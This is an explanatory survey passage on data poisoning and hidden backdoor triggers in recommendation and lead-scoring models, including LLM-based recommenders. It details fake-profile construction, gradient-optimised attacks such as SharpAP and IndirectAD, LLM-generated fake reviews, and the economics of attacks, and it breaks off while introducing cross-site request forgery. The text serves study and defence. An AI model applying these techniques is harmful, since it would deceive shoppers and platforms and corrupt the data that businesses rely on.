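# Data poisoning and hidden triggers in recommendation and lead-scoring models

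## How these models learn from customer behaviour, and who can write to the data

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters the records a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model makes the errors they want. Recommendation and lead-scoring models are particularly vulnerable because the public writes much of their training data. Recommendation models, or recommenders, pick the products, songs or videos that a site shows to each visitor. Lead-scoring models estimate how likely each possible customer, or "lead", is to buy, so that sales staff know whom to call first. Anyone who opens an account, lists a product or fills in a form adds a record to such a system, and a higher place in the resulting ranking can be worth money.

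A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a string in a product title or a combination of values in a form. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model or its code.

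### Learning from a table of users and items

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which infers what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell holds the user's star rating for the item or an implicit sign of interest, such as a click or a like. Nearly all cells are empty. The model estimates the missing values and shows each user the items with the highest estimates.

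Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each bought a tent and a camping stove, and Ana and Ben have also bought a headlamp. A user-based method compares customers' rows in the purchase table and recommends the headlamp to Carla because her row resembles the other two. An item-based method compares the items' columns and also recommends the headlamp, because the people who bought it overlap with those who bought the tent. Now suppose someone uses a fourth account to buy the tent, the stove and one brand of water filter. The filter's column becomes slightly more similar to the tent's, so Carla is slightly more likely to see the filter. The table doesn't show whether the account was opened by a camper or by the filter's maker.

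Larger systems compress the table. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, list several designs, of which matrix factorisation is the easiest to picture. It assumes that a small number of hidden factors explain past behaviour, so each user and each item gets a short list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists together gives the estimate for that pair. Graph-based recommenders instead run random walks over a network that links users to items, and deep-learning recommenders fit a neural network to the same interactions. Whatever the design, training has one general form, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write as

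$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}_{rec}(f_{\Theta}(\mathcal{D}))$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data, $f_{\Theta}$ is the model, and $\Theta$ is the set of its adjustable numbers. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is a penalty that grows as the model's predictions get further from recorded behaviour. Training searches for the values of $\Theta$ that make this penalty smallest, and a fake purchase adds to the penalty just as a real one does.

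Some newer recommenders run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) examines two of them. LLaRA takes in text listing the titles of items a user has clicked and the titles of some candidates, and outputs the title of the next item. TALLRec also reads item titles, but answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to recommend an item. The training data therefore includes item titles, which sellers write.

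### Learning from past leads and their outcomes

A lead usually begins as a record in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps its contacts with customers. Older lead scoring adds up points that the marketing team sets by hand. *The relevance of lead prioritization* (González-Flores, Rubiano-Moreno and Sosa-Gómez, 2025) describes a software company that gave 30 points for requesting a quote, 10 for downloading content and 5 for a webinar. A predictive model replaces these points with patterns it learns from past leads.

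The model needs two things about each past lead. These are its features, which are what the company knew about the lead at the time, and an outcome label, which is the recorded result the model learns to predict. The features must date from before the outcome. *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction* (2015) describes the usual method, which takes every lead in the pipeline on one date, with its features, and labels each as won or not won on a later date. The trained model then gives each new lead a lead score, its estimate of how likely the lead is to become a customer.

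González-Flores and colleagues cleaned 23,154 CRM records of 67 fields each down to 16,600 records of 22 fields. They trained fifteen kinds of classifier on 70% of these records to predict whether a lead had become a "qualified opportunity". The best was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It reached 98.39% accuracy, but a dummy model that puts every lead in the larger class reached 88.16%. The most useful features included the lead's source and its status. Status changes as a sale proceeds, so some of the accuracy may come from information that a new lead does not have. Source is more relevant to poisoning, because a tracking link or an outside supplier can fill in that field.

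*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a much larger system at a carmaker. The model learned from 9.2 million past leads, about 1.5% of which produced a firm order within 30 days. Each lead had 47 tabular features and transcripts of sales conversations. The model ranks incoming leads, and the top 10,000 each day go to sales specialists. The order labels reflect the specialists' effort as well as the buyers' interest, and sales teams rarely treat all leads alike, as Eric Siegel and Michael Albert explain in INFORMS's *To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

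### From a click or a form to the next model

The table below shows what happens to one click in an online shop and one form on a company's website. The last column shows who can write to the data at each stage.

| Stage | A click in a shop | A form on a company's site | Who can write here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The site logs the account, the item and the time | The site creates a lead with name, email, employer and source | Anyone with a browser or an account; sellers, through item text; lead suppliers, through bulk uploads |
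| Storage | The click joins the interaction table | The CRM adds page visits and purchased company data | Data vendors; employees with database access |
| Labelling | The click itself counts as interest | A salesperson closes the lead as qualified or disqualified, or a sale goes through | The person clicking; sales staff; suppliers who report outcomes |
| Training | The model fits the table | The model fits the closed leads | Employees; outside trainers; suppliers of ready-made models |
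| Use and retraining | Recommendations attract new clicks | Scores direct calls, and calls affect outcomes | All of the above, again |

Recommendation and lead-scoring models differ most in how their data is labelled. In a recommendation model, a click is both a behaviour and a label showing interest, so whoever clicks supplies the label too. In lead scoring, the person who fills in a form supplies only features, and the label arrives days or weeks later, generally from someone else. A lead-scoring model is therefore harder for an outsider to poison, unless the label is set by something the outsider can fake.

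According to Microsoft's *Configure predictive lead scoring*, the sales software Dynamics 365 trains on closed leads from a window of three months to two years, and needs at least 40 qualified and 40 disqualified leads. At that minimum, a single record is 1.25% of the training data. Newly closed leads take about four hours to reach the store from which the model trains. Once a company publishes a model, the software retrains it every 15 days by default, according to Microsoft's editing guide. The new model replaces the current one if it is at least 95% as accurate, or if the current one is more than three months old. This rule protects against a general collapse in quality, but a model that scores most leads correctly and one supplier's leads wrongly could pass it.

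The carmaker's loop is slower. It waits 30 days for outcomes and updates monthly, and each update starts from the previous month's parameters. Zhang presents this carryover as a way to accumulate knowledge. The effect of one month's bad data could therefore outlast that month's records, although Zhang did not test this.

The number of entry points grows with the number of fields and tables. Salesforce's Einstein Lead Scoring analyses all historical fields on the lead record, including any that the customer company has added. Kumo's *Lead Scoring* documentation combines separate tables of leads, their responses to marketing and later events, and suggests adding web logs and data on organisations. Once these sources are in one training table, a false row can look identical to a genuine one. Provenance might distinguish them, as it is the record of where data or a model came from, who supplied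 it and what anyone has done to it since.

### What counts as poisoning

The most widely used vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It divides attacks by when they happen. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Data poisoning means inserting or modifying training samples, and model poisoning means changing the parameters. After training, the attacker can only alter the inputs, and doing so to obtain a wrong prediction is called evasion.

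Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an online marketplace. Someone who temporarily alters a product listing or one user's browsing history changes what that user sees in that session, while someone who gets false purchase records into the training data changes the model, and with it many users' recommendations, until the company trains a clean one. But if the marketplace logs the manipulated session and later trains on it, the first kind of attack also becomes poisoning.

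A backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to plant the trigger in training records and later to present an input that carries it. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though they add that control of the source code can serve instead, for example when a company outsources training. This requirement is an obstacle in many fields, but in shops and sales people often have both kinds of access through normal business. A seller edits titles before and after retraining, and a person who has submitted one form can submit another. The attacker may still be unable to set the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "clean-label" when the attacker supplies samples but does not control their labels.

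Much fraud never enters a model's training data. A fake review deceives only the shoppers who read it, unless the shop's recommender learns from ratings, in which case the review also becomes training data. Whether a junk lead becomes training data can depend on how sales staff handle and record it. Kumo's sample set-up trains only on leads that sales staff had reached, so a fake lead that nobody contacts stays out. In Dynamics 365, a salesperson who closes a fake lead as disqualified turns it into a negative example for the next model. That is harmless or even useful if the lead is recognisable junk, but less so if it closely imitates a group of real customers.

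### The attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation

A poisoner does not edit the model's output directly. The attacker picks records, the victim trains on those records together with the genuine ones, and the attacker's success depends on the model that comes out. Wang and colleagues express this as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathcal{D}_M^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_M} \; \mathcal{A}(\Theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}_{rec}(f_{\Theta}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_M))$$

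Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the genuine data and $\mathcal{D}_M$ is the attacker's data. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, run on both sets combined. $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker, for instance by the number of real users who see a certain product. The attacker's budget also limits the size of $\mathcal{D}_M$.

$\mathcal{A}$ can be calculated only after training ends, so an attacker would have to train the victim's model twice to compare two candidate sets of fake accounts exactly. Outsiders cannot do that, so they train a substitute model, adjust the fake records, train again, and hope that the result carries over to the real system. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the design of the victim's model and has only part of its data. They consider this realistic because parts of Amazon's and Steam's data are public,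 but they acknowledge that data from an unrelated platform would make a poorer substitute.

For a backdoor, $\mathcal{A}$ has two parts: the model should give the attacker's output when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent. Ning and colleagues show why ordinary training can achieve both. The victim minimises the sum of the losses on the genuine and poisoned examples. Since genuine examples seldom contain the trigger, the two groups rarely conflict, and a flexible model can fit both.

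The same expression applies to lead scoring if the loss compares scores with outcome labels. The attacker then has fewer options, because much of $\mathcal{D}_M$ depends on what a salesperson later records.

### Attackers, by what they can touch

Shoppers and competitors can add interactions to the data. They can attack through fake profiles, which are accounts the attacker controls and fills with invented clicks, purchases or ratings. Making one account may be cheap, but making many takes money and labour, and sites often limit registrations from one device or internet address. Mao and colleagues therefore limit their attacker's fake accounts to at most 0.1% of the user base. Nguyen and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy the labour by paying crowd workers a small fee for each fraudulent rating.

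Sellers supply the titles, descriptions and images of their own items, and they can also open shopper accounts. Their text is a direct input to a recommender built on an LLM, but it has no effect on one that learns only from the user-item table.

Lead suppliers, such as affiliates paid per lead, write the features of whole batches of leads. Some also influence the labels, when the buyer's system bases them on an event the supplier can arrange or report, such as a booked meeting. Data vendors fill in fields like industry or company size on leads that other people submitted. They can change many records but rarely the labels.

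Employees and outside trainers may be able to change the records, labels, code and finished parameters. Access varies within a company. Configuring the scoring model in Dynamics 365 requires an administrator role, but any salesperson who closes a lead creates a label. Ning and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who plants a trigger in a shop's recommender and sells it to retailers, but they cite no real case. They also note that small companies that cannot afford to train their own models rely on open LLMs or hand the training to a third party, which gives people outside the company an insider's ability to alter the model.

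These attackers have four aims. Promotion gets a target item, such as a product or video, recommended more often, and demotion gets a rival's item recommended less often. Wang and colleagues attribute both mostly to individual vendors. The third aim is to degrade recommendations in general, which they associate with the platform's competitors. The fourth is to plant a backdoor, a condition the attacker can use later. In lead scoring, when only 10,000 leads a day go to the sales team, as at Zhang's carmaker, each false lead promoted into the top group pushes a real one out.

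### How researchers measure an attack

Studies of these attacks report a few figures. The first number in the examples comes from Mao and colleagues, and the rest are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate, in accounts | Fake accounts as a share of the platform's users | 500 fake accounts on a platform of one million users: 0.05% |
| Poisoning rate, in records | The attacker's records as a share of all training records | 100 false records beside 9,900 genuine ones: 1% |
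| Attack success rate | Share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output | 190 of 200 titles with the trigger: 95% |
| Clean accuracy | The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger | 9,100 of 10,000 ordinary leads classified correctly: 91% |
| Hit ratio (HR@20) | Share of real users with the target item in their top 20 | 50 of 10,000 real users: 0.5% |

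Poisoning rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Mao and colleagues report a share of accounts, while Ning and colleagues report a share of training examples. If fake accounts make up 0.05% of all accounts and click twice as often as real ones, they supply about 0.1% of the records. When positive outcomes are rare, a small share of the records can also be a much larger share of the positive examples. About 138,000 of Zhang's 9.2 million leads were positive, so adding 9,200 false leads with positive labels would make them 0.1% of the records and about 6% of the positive examples.

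Clean accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The dummy model of González-Flores and colleagues classified 88.16% of leads correctly without finding one qualified opportunity, so poisoning could make a lead-scoring model much less useful while barely changing its accuracy. Attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a model may already favour some of the items that receive the trigger. Ning and colleagues account for this in one of their two recommenders, which outputs only yes or no, by counting an attack as successful when adding the trigger changes a "no" to a "yes".

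"Hit ratio" has two uses in this literature. As a measure of quality, it is the share of users for whom the item they actually chose next appears near the top of the list, so a high value means the recommendations are good. HR@20, as defined in the table, is instead about the attacker's target item, so a high value means the attack worked.

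## How fake accounts change what a recommender suggests

In the camping shop described earlier, one extra account brought a water filter's column slightly closer to the tent's. Cosine similarity, a common measure in item-based recommenders, puts a number on that closeness. For two items $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i \, n_j}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of people who bought each item and $n_{ij}$ is the number who bought both. The value is 0 when nobody bought both and 1 when exactly the same people bought each.

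Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers. The tent has 400 buyers, the filter has 25, and one person bought both, so their similarity is 1/√(400 × 25) = 0.01. A lantern has 100 buyers, 24 of whom also bought the tent, so its similarity to the tent is 24/√(400 × 100) = 0.12. The shop therefore recommends the lantern, not the filter, to people who buy the tent. Now the filter's maker opens twenty accounts and buys both the tent and the filter with each. The tent has 420 buyers, the filter has 45, and 21 people appear to have bought both. The filter's similarity to the tent rises to 21/√(420 × 45), or about 0.15, while the lantern's falls to 0.117. The filter now ranks above the lantern, which 24 real customers bought with the tent. The twenty accounts are only 0.05% of the shop's customers, and fourteen would have been just enough to put the filter ahead.

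The similarity rises because the twenty accounts bought both items. If they had bought only the filter, its similarity to the tent would have fallen from 0.01 to about 0.007. The attack also depends on the filter having few buyers. A target with 2,500 buyers, ten of whom had bought the tent, would start from the same 0.01, but twenty accounts would raise it only to 0.03.

### Profiles written by hand

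An account that has bought only a tent and a water filter looks odd, so attackers pad their fake profiles with other items. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard parts of a fake profile. Each profile contains the target item and some filler items that make the account resemble a real customer's. It may also contain "selected" items, such as the tent, which the attacker picks for their effect on the model.

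Researchers began studying such profiles systematically in the early 2000s under the name "shilling attacks", after the shill who poses as a customer to help a seller. Their first profiles followed simple recipes. A random profile gives the target the top rating and rates randomly chosen filler items around the site's overall average. An average profile rates each filler item near that item's own average, which looks more natural but requires the attacker to know those averages. A bandwagon profile adds bestsellers because many real users have them in their profiles too, which makes those users count as similar to the fake one. A segment profile pairs the target with items that one audience likes, such as a new horror film with well-known horror films, creating the same kind of link as the one between the tent and the filter.

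These recipes worked on the recommenders of their time. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues simulated several of them in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) and found that user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to particular fake profiles. Hybrid recommenders, which combine several methods, seemed less vulnerable.

The simplest attacks do very little against newer models. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested fake profiles made up of random items, and others with 10% bestsellers and 90% random items, on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. They added one fake account for every hundred real ones and counted a hit when any of five target films reached a user's top 20 recommendations. One of the models they attacked was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and purchases that gives recorded interactions more weight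 than empty cells. The share of users with a hit was 6.1% without an attack, 6.2% with random profiles and 6.3% with the bestseller profiles. Both increases are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Profiles computed against a substitute model

A better profile is hard to find by trial and error. On MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues let each fake account interact with 38 of 3,232 films, matching the average for a real user. That allows roughly 10⁸⁸ profiles for a single account. Most recent attacks therefore use gradients, which measure how much a result changes when one input changes slightly.

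The attacker first needs a measure of failure to reduce. Xie and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{u} \log \frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_{v}\exp(\hat r_{uv})}$$

where $\hat r_{ut}$ is the model's estimate of how much real user $u$ would like target item $t$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all items. The fraction is the target's share of the user's total score, so the loss falls as the target overtakes other items in real users' rankings. The search then goes round a loop:

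1. The attacker adds a first set of fake profiles to whatever genuine data they hold and trains a substitute model on both.
2. They calculate the attack loss on the substitute's estimates for real users.
3. They take the gradient of that loss with respect to every cell in the fake rows. It shows which clicks, added or removed, would help the target most.
4. They adjust the cells accordingly. This produces fractions, which no shop would record, so a "projection" step turns the largest entries in each row into clicks and the others into blanks. The new profiles go back to the first step.

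Step 3 is the most difficult because the calculation has to trace how a fake click would change the trained parameters, and how those would change the target's score. Jiaxi Tang, Hongyi Wen and Ke Wang argued in 2020 that earlier attacks had approximated this too crudely, and proposed a more exact calculation. Researchers commonly use their attack, often called RevAdv, as a baseline, including in the IndirectAD experiments described below.

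Adding more clicks to each fake profile does not always strengthen an attack. When Xie and colleagues varied the limit on clicks per profile from half the length of the average user's history to four times that length, the attacks first became stronger and then weaker. The researchers suggest that the extra items add noise.

### Why the profiles also work on other models

The attacker optimises against the substitute model, but the shop runs a different one. Mao and colleagues explain that the attack carries over because the fake profiles alter the table of users and items, and every collaborative-filtering model learns from the patterns in that table. In the camping shop, the link between the tent and the filter directly raises their similarity in an item-based method. Matrix factorisation produces a similar result, since it can fit accounts that bought both items only by giving the two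 items compatible lists of numbers.

Fake profiles have less effect when the victim's model differs from the substitute the attacker optimised them against. Xie and colleagues optimised RevAdv profiles against WRMF on MovieLens-1M and then trained four models on the poisoned data. When the victim was also WRMF, the share of users with a target film in their top ten rose by 32% relative to the clean data. The rise was 16% for BPR, which learns to rank an item a user chose above one they didn't, and 22% and 18% for the graph-based models LightGCN and SGL. The optimisation had partly fitted the profiles to quirks specific to WRMF.

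Their remedy, SharpAP, optimises the profiles for a slightly worse model than the one the attacker has. In the notation used earlier, with $\mathcal{D}_M$ for the attacker's data and $\Theta^*$ for the substitute's trained parameters, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_M}\; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{atk}(\Theta^* + \Delta)$$

Before each update of the fake profiles, the attacker shifts the substitute model's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the profiles against this shifted model. Profiles that still work after such shifts depend less on the exact parameters, and each round requires only one extra gradient calculation.

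Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. Write $A_s$ for the attack loss on the substitute, $A_v$ for the attack loss on the victim, and $g$ for the steepness of the loss at the substitute's parameters. If the victim's parameters lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the substitute's, and the loss curves no faster than a constant $L$ allows, then

$$A_v \le A_s + \epsilon g + \tfrac{1}{2}L\epsilon^2$$

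Older attacks reduce only $A_s$, while SharpAP also reduces $g$. Its assumption about distance is the weak point, because in matrix factorisation, rotating all the users' and items' lists of numbers together leaves every prediction unchanged. Two models that make identical predictions may therefore have parameters that are far apart, so the support for SharpAP comes mainly from its experiments.

SharpAP helped most on models unlike the substitute, as one would expect. Adding it to the RevAdv attack, with 60 fake accounts on MovieLens-1M, raised BPR's hit ratio from 3.3% to 4.3%, compared with 2.9% with no attack. LightGCN's hit ratio rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, compared with 4.2% with no attack. The gain was smaller on WRMF, the substitute's own design, where the hit ratio rose from 7.4% to 7.8%. The attacks were much weaker on a larger Amazon book dataset with 52,643 users and 91,599 items.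 There, the best of five attacks combined with SharpAP raised WRMF's hit ratio from 0.16% to 0.21%.

Xie and colleagues also tried LightGCN as the substitute and concluded that its profiles transfer less well, perhaps because they overfit to its more complex design. This comparison needs some caution because two of the hit ratios for RevAdv with SharpAP are identical for both substitutes, and the clean result for one victim model differs between the two sets of results, although it should not depend on the substitute.

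### IndirectAD and the bridge item

All of these attacks push the target directly at real users. If those users have little in common with the target's few genuine buyers, a small number of fake accounts may not be enough. IndirectAD, the attack by Mao and colleagues, instead promotes the target together with a bridge item that the intended audience is already likely to accept. Each fake profile contains both items, so a model that learns to recommend the bridge item also learns to place the target near it.

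The attacker chooses the bridge by experiment on the substitute. For each candidate item they run one round of optimisation to promote it and record how far the attack loss falls, then pick the item with the largest fall. They optimise the profiles with a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{target} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{bridge}$$

and Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives both items equal weight. The exact value matters little. When they varied it between 0.1 and 0.9, the hit ratio stayed between 0.95% and 1.04%.

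The choice of bridge matters more. With a cruder rule, which picks an item that the audience already ranks higher than other users do, the attack reached about half of IndirectAD's hit ratio on Amazon Books, where direct injection had a hit ratio of zero. Computing time isn't a major obstacle either, because testing only the 500 most popular candidates took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

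Mao and colleagues ran the attack on data from Amazon book purchases, Amazon art-supply purchases, Steam games, and MovieLens-1M. They always used WRMF as the substitute. The victims were WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, which learn by compressing interaction histories and reconstructing them. To imitate an attacker with old or incomplete data, they built the fake profiles from half of the users and trained the victims on the full set. The target item was between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The table gives the share of the intended audience who had the target in their top 20 recommendations when WRMF was the victim.

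| Data | Fake accounts at 0.1% / 0.05% | No attack | Direct injection, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 10 / 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% | 0.38% |
| Amazon Arts | 9 / 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 15 / 7 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 / 1 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% | 6.20% |

The attack transferred well to the neural networks at the higher rate but unevenly at the lower one. On Amazon Books, ItemAE and Mult-VAE both reached 0.76% at the 0.1% rate. At the 0.05% rate, ItemAE reached 0.10% and Mult-VAE reached 0.48%.

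These percentages represent small numbers of people. Every result for Amazon Books in this experiment is a multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 users. If so, 1.14% is twelve people, 0.38% is four, and 0.10% is one. The poisoning rates are percentages of the half of the users from which Mao and colleagues built the attack. Ten fake accounts equal 0.046% of all 21,965 users in the Books data, and five equal 0.023%.

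The MovieLens results are weaker evidence. Mao and colleagues measured the clean models twice, once alongside each poisoning rate, and got results that differ by up to 0.63 percentage points. Most of IndirectAD's gains on MovieLens are smaller than that difference.

The hit ratio also depends heavily on the audience. The Books figures in the table come from a cluster of users with similar histories, for whom one bridge item can suit many people. When Mao and colleagues drew a random third of all users, WRMF's hit ratio was 0.40% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower one. If that group held some 7,300 people, 0.40% is about 29 of them and 0.01% is roughly one. The ten accounts then reached more people than in the cluster but a much smaller share of the intended audience. Less popular targets also did worse, with a random-audience hit ratio of 0.15% at the 0.1% rate for items in the bottom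 half by popularity.

Direct injection also had some effect on random audiences, although the main results show zero. In a separate set of repeated runs on the Books data, direct injection reached 0.31% and IndirectAD reached 0.74% with ten fake accounts. With five accounts, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%. The bridge item clearly helps with ten accounts, but its advantage with five is much less certain because the difference is within the variation between runs.

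Mao and colleagues tested the attack on public data sets and do not claim that it would work on a commercial platform. They point out that a low poisoning rate reduces only the number of fake accounts needed. The attacker still has to register those accounts, time their activity believably and get past bot and fraud detection. Pairing the same two items in every fake profile also leaves a pattern that a defender can search for.

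### Choosing an audience

Several other results support the idea that a narrow audience is a better target than the whole site. Xie and colleagues tried to promote popular films to the 1,705 women in MovieLens-1M without changing the 4,309 men's lists. On WRMF, women were 2.7 percentage points more likely than men to have a target film in their top ten before the attack. RevAdv widened the gap to 4.1 points, and SharpAP to 5.4. For unpopular films, the gap was 0.1 points with RevAdv and 1.1 with SharpAP. Xie and colleagues call this a 600% improvement, which is correct as a ratio but is a gain of only one point.

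In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary attacks cannot separate audiences well. As the number of malicious participants grows, the target item is recommended to everyone, because different groups' histories overlap. Their own attack imitates both users who have bought certain items and users who haven't, promoting the target item to the first group and demoting it for the second. A seller of health supplements could define the first group as people who have bought medicines or walking sticks.

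### Reviews as part of the profile

Some recommenders use reviews as well as ratings, and Yang and colleagues built an attack, RAGAN, that generates both. Its first part is a generator that creates fake profiles from the histories of real users who bought items similar to the target. It keeps the parts of each history that are easiest to reproduce, gives the target the top rating, and uses a language model to write a matching review for every rating. The second part is a substitute recommender that also uses reviews and measures how well the target is doing in its recommendations. The third is a detector trained to tell fake profiles from real ones, which the generator learns to evade.

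The earlier version of this attack, R-Trojan, used GPT-2 to write reviews, which were often incoherent. RAGAN uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. For each review, the model receives the product's title, description and picture, the rating to justify, three real reviews as examples, and an instruction to write from a particular point of view, such as a price-conscious buyer's. These reviews read like ordinary customer reviews, so they may also persuade shoppers directly, regardless of their effect on the recommender.

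RAGAN's hit ratios are much higher than IndirectAD's. Yang and colleagues tested RAGAN on DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text, with Amazon data on musical instruments. When fake accounts made up 0.5% of users, 33% of real users had the target item in their top ten recommendations, compared with 12% for R-Trojan and none without an attack. With 3% fake accounts, RAGAN's figure rose to 56%. The attack also worked on models that don't use text, reaching 63% on WRMF and 26% on LightGCN with 3% fake accounts. With access to only half of the data, it reached 58% and 22%.

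The dataset's small size explains much of this. The musical-instrument set has 1,429 users, 900 items and about 11 reviews per item. At 3%, 43 fake accounts each give the target five stars, which adds about four times as many ratings as the average item has. A top-ten list also covers more than 1% of a 900-item catalogue. Even the old random profiles reached 26% on WRMF in this setting, although they had no measurable effect in Xie and colleagues' tests.

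The review text itself explains part of the result on DeepCoNN. When Yang and colleagues left out the example reviews, the 3% result fell from 56% to 41%. On WRMF it fell from 63% to 56%, but WRMF doesn't use the reviews, so this drop must have another cause. Most likely, better text gives the substitute better feedback, which leads to better fake ratings.

### Whether an attacker needs 1% of the users

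A common objection to this research is that the attacks require too many fake accounts. Mao and colleagues report that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 on a site with a million users. Large sites would be at little risk if that were a real minimum.

The experiments do not support a fixed minimum number of fake accounts. IndirectAD had a measurable effect on clustered users with ten accounts among 21,965, and RAGAN with seven among 1,429. Yan and colleagues report strong promotion to a chosen subgroup when 0.1% of participants are malicious, but they studied a federated recommender, in which each user's device trains on its own data and sends the server model updates instead of a click history. A malicious participant can write these updates directly, which gives them more power than a shopper with a fake account,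 so the 0.1% figure is weak evidence about ordinary shops.

A rate of 1% doesn't guarantee success either. Xie and colleagues used that rate in their main experiments, and on Amazon books it changed the hit ratio by only 0.05 percentage points.

The share of all users is the wrong basis for a threshold, because the formula for cosine similarity does not include the number of customers in the shop. The twenty accounts that linked the filter to the tent would have worked just as well in a shop with four million customers, where they would be 0.0005% of the total, as long as the tent still had 400 buyers. If the bigger shop also sold a hundred times as many tents, lanterns and filters, the maker would need a hundred times as many accounts. A model trained on the whole table at once does not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the number of accounts needed probably still depends more on how much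 genuine data there is around the target and its neighbours than on the size of the platform. Even large shops have many groups of products with few buyers.

A larger catalogue does protect a recommender in another way, because more items compete for each place in the list. When Xie and colleagues raised the share of fake accounts from 1% to 9%, the attacks improved much more on MovieLens-1M, which has 3,232 items, than on Gowalla, a set of location check-ins with 14,007 items.

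### What a hit ratio near 1% is worth

The table below estimates how many real people each fake account reaches, a useful measure for the attacker that none of these studies reports. Each estimate uses the percentages from a single experiment and subtracts the users who would have seen the target anyway.

| Experiment | Fake accounts | Real users gained | Gained per fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
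| Mao and colleagues, Amazon Books, WRMF | 10 | about 12 | 1.2 |
| Mao and colleagues, Steam, WRMF | 15 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 60 | about 148 | 2.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, Amazon books, WRMF | 526 | about 26 | 0.05 |
| Yang and colleagues, musical instruments, DeepCoNN | 7 | about 470 | 67 |

The rows use different list lengths and numbers of target items, so their figures are comparable only as orders of magnitude. On the larger Amazon data sets, an attacker needs roughly one to twenty fake accounts for each exposed customer. The high figure in the last row comes from the smallest data set.

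Suppose 1,000 fake accounts put an item into the lists of 1,200 people, the ratio in the first row. If 2% of them click on it and one clicker in twenty buys, the attack produces 24 clicks and about one sale. If the item stays in their lists for thirty visits and people respond at the same rate each time, it produces 36 sales. At a profit of $10 per sale, those bring in $360, so the attack loses money if each account costs more than 36 cents, including any purchases needed to make it look real. At a profit of $500 per sale, the limit is $18. These rates and prices are invented, but they suggest that promotion on this scale makes little sense for a cheap paperback and could pay for expensive goods or a fraudulent offer. The calculation also changes where clicks are free, as on a site that trains on page views, or where the attacker earns money from each view.

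HR@20 counts twentieth place the same as first, so the target's position in the list also matters. The ranking scores that Mao and colleagues report imply that clustered users who saw the target typically saw it in about seventh place. In a random audience, about 0.18% of users had it in their top ten and 0.40% had it in their top 20. The target remained almost invisible to everyone else. After the attack, its average position for the clustered users was around 19,650th out of 20,679 items.

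Mao, Xie, Yang and their colleagues all used fixed data sets, in which no real user responds to a recommendation, so these figures don't include the effect of customers' reactions. When real customers click on a promoted item, their clicks enter the training data as genuine interest, and the item could keep its place after the shop deletes the fake accounts. It is equally possible that the item loses its place, because some recommenders may stop showing an item that people see and ignore.

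## What has been shown and seen on live platforms

The attacks in the previous section targeted models that the researchers had trained themselves on public data sets. A working site also filters out fraud, combines several kinds of recommendation and changes its methods without notice. Three teams tested manipulation under those conditions between 2013 and 2019. The companies have had years to change their systems since then, so the results describe the sites as they were at the time.

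### Actions planted in users' histories

In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues manipulated personalized suggestions on YouTube, Google and Amazon using cross-site request forgery. When someone visits a web page that the attacker controls, hidden code on the page makes the visitor's browser send requests to another site, such as YouTube. If the visitor is logged in to YouTube, it records the requests as the visitor's own viewing.

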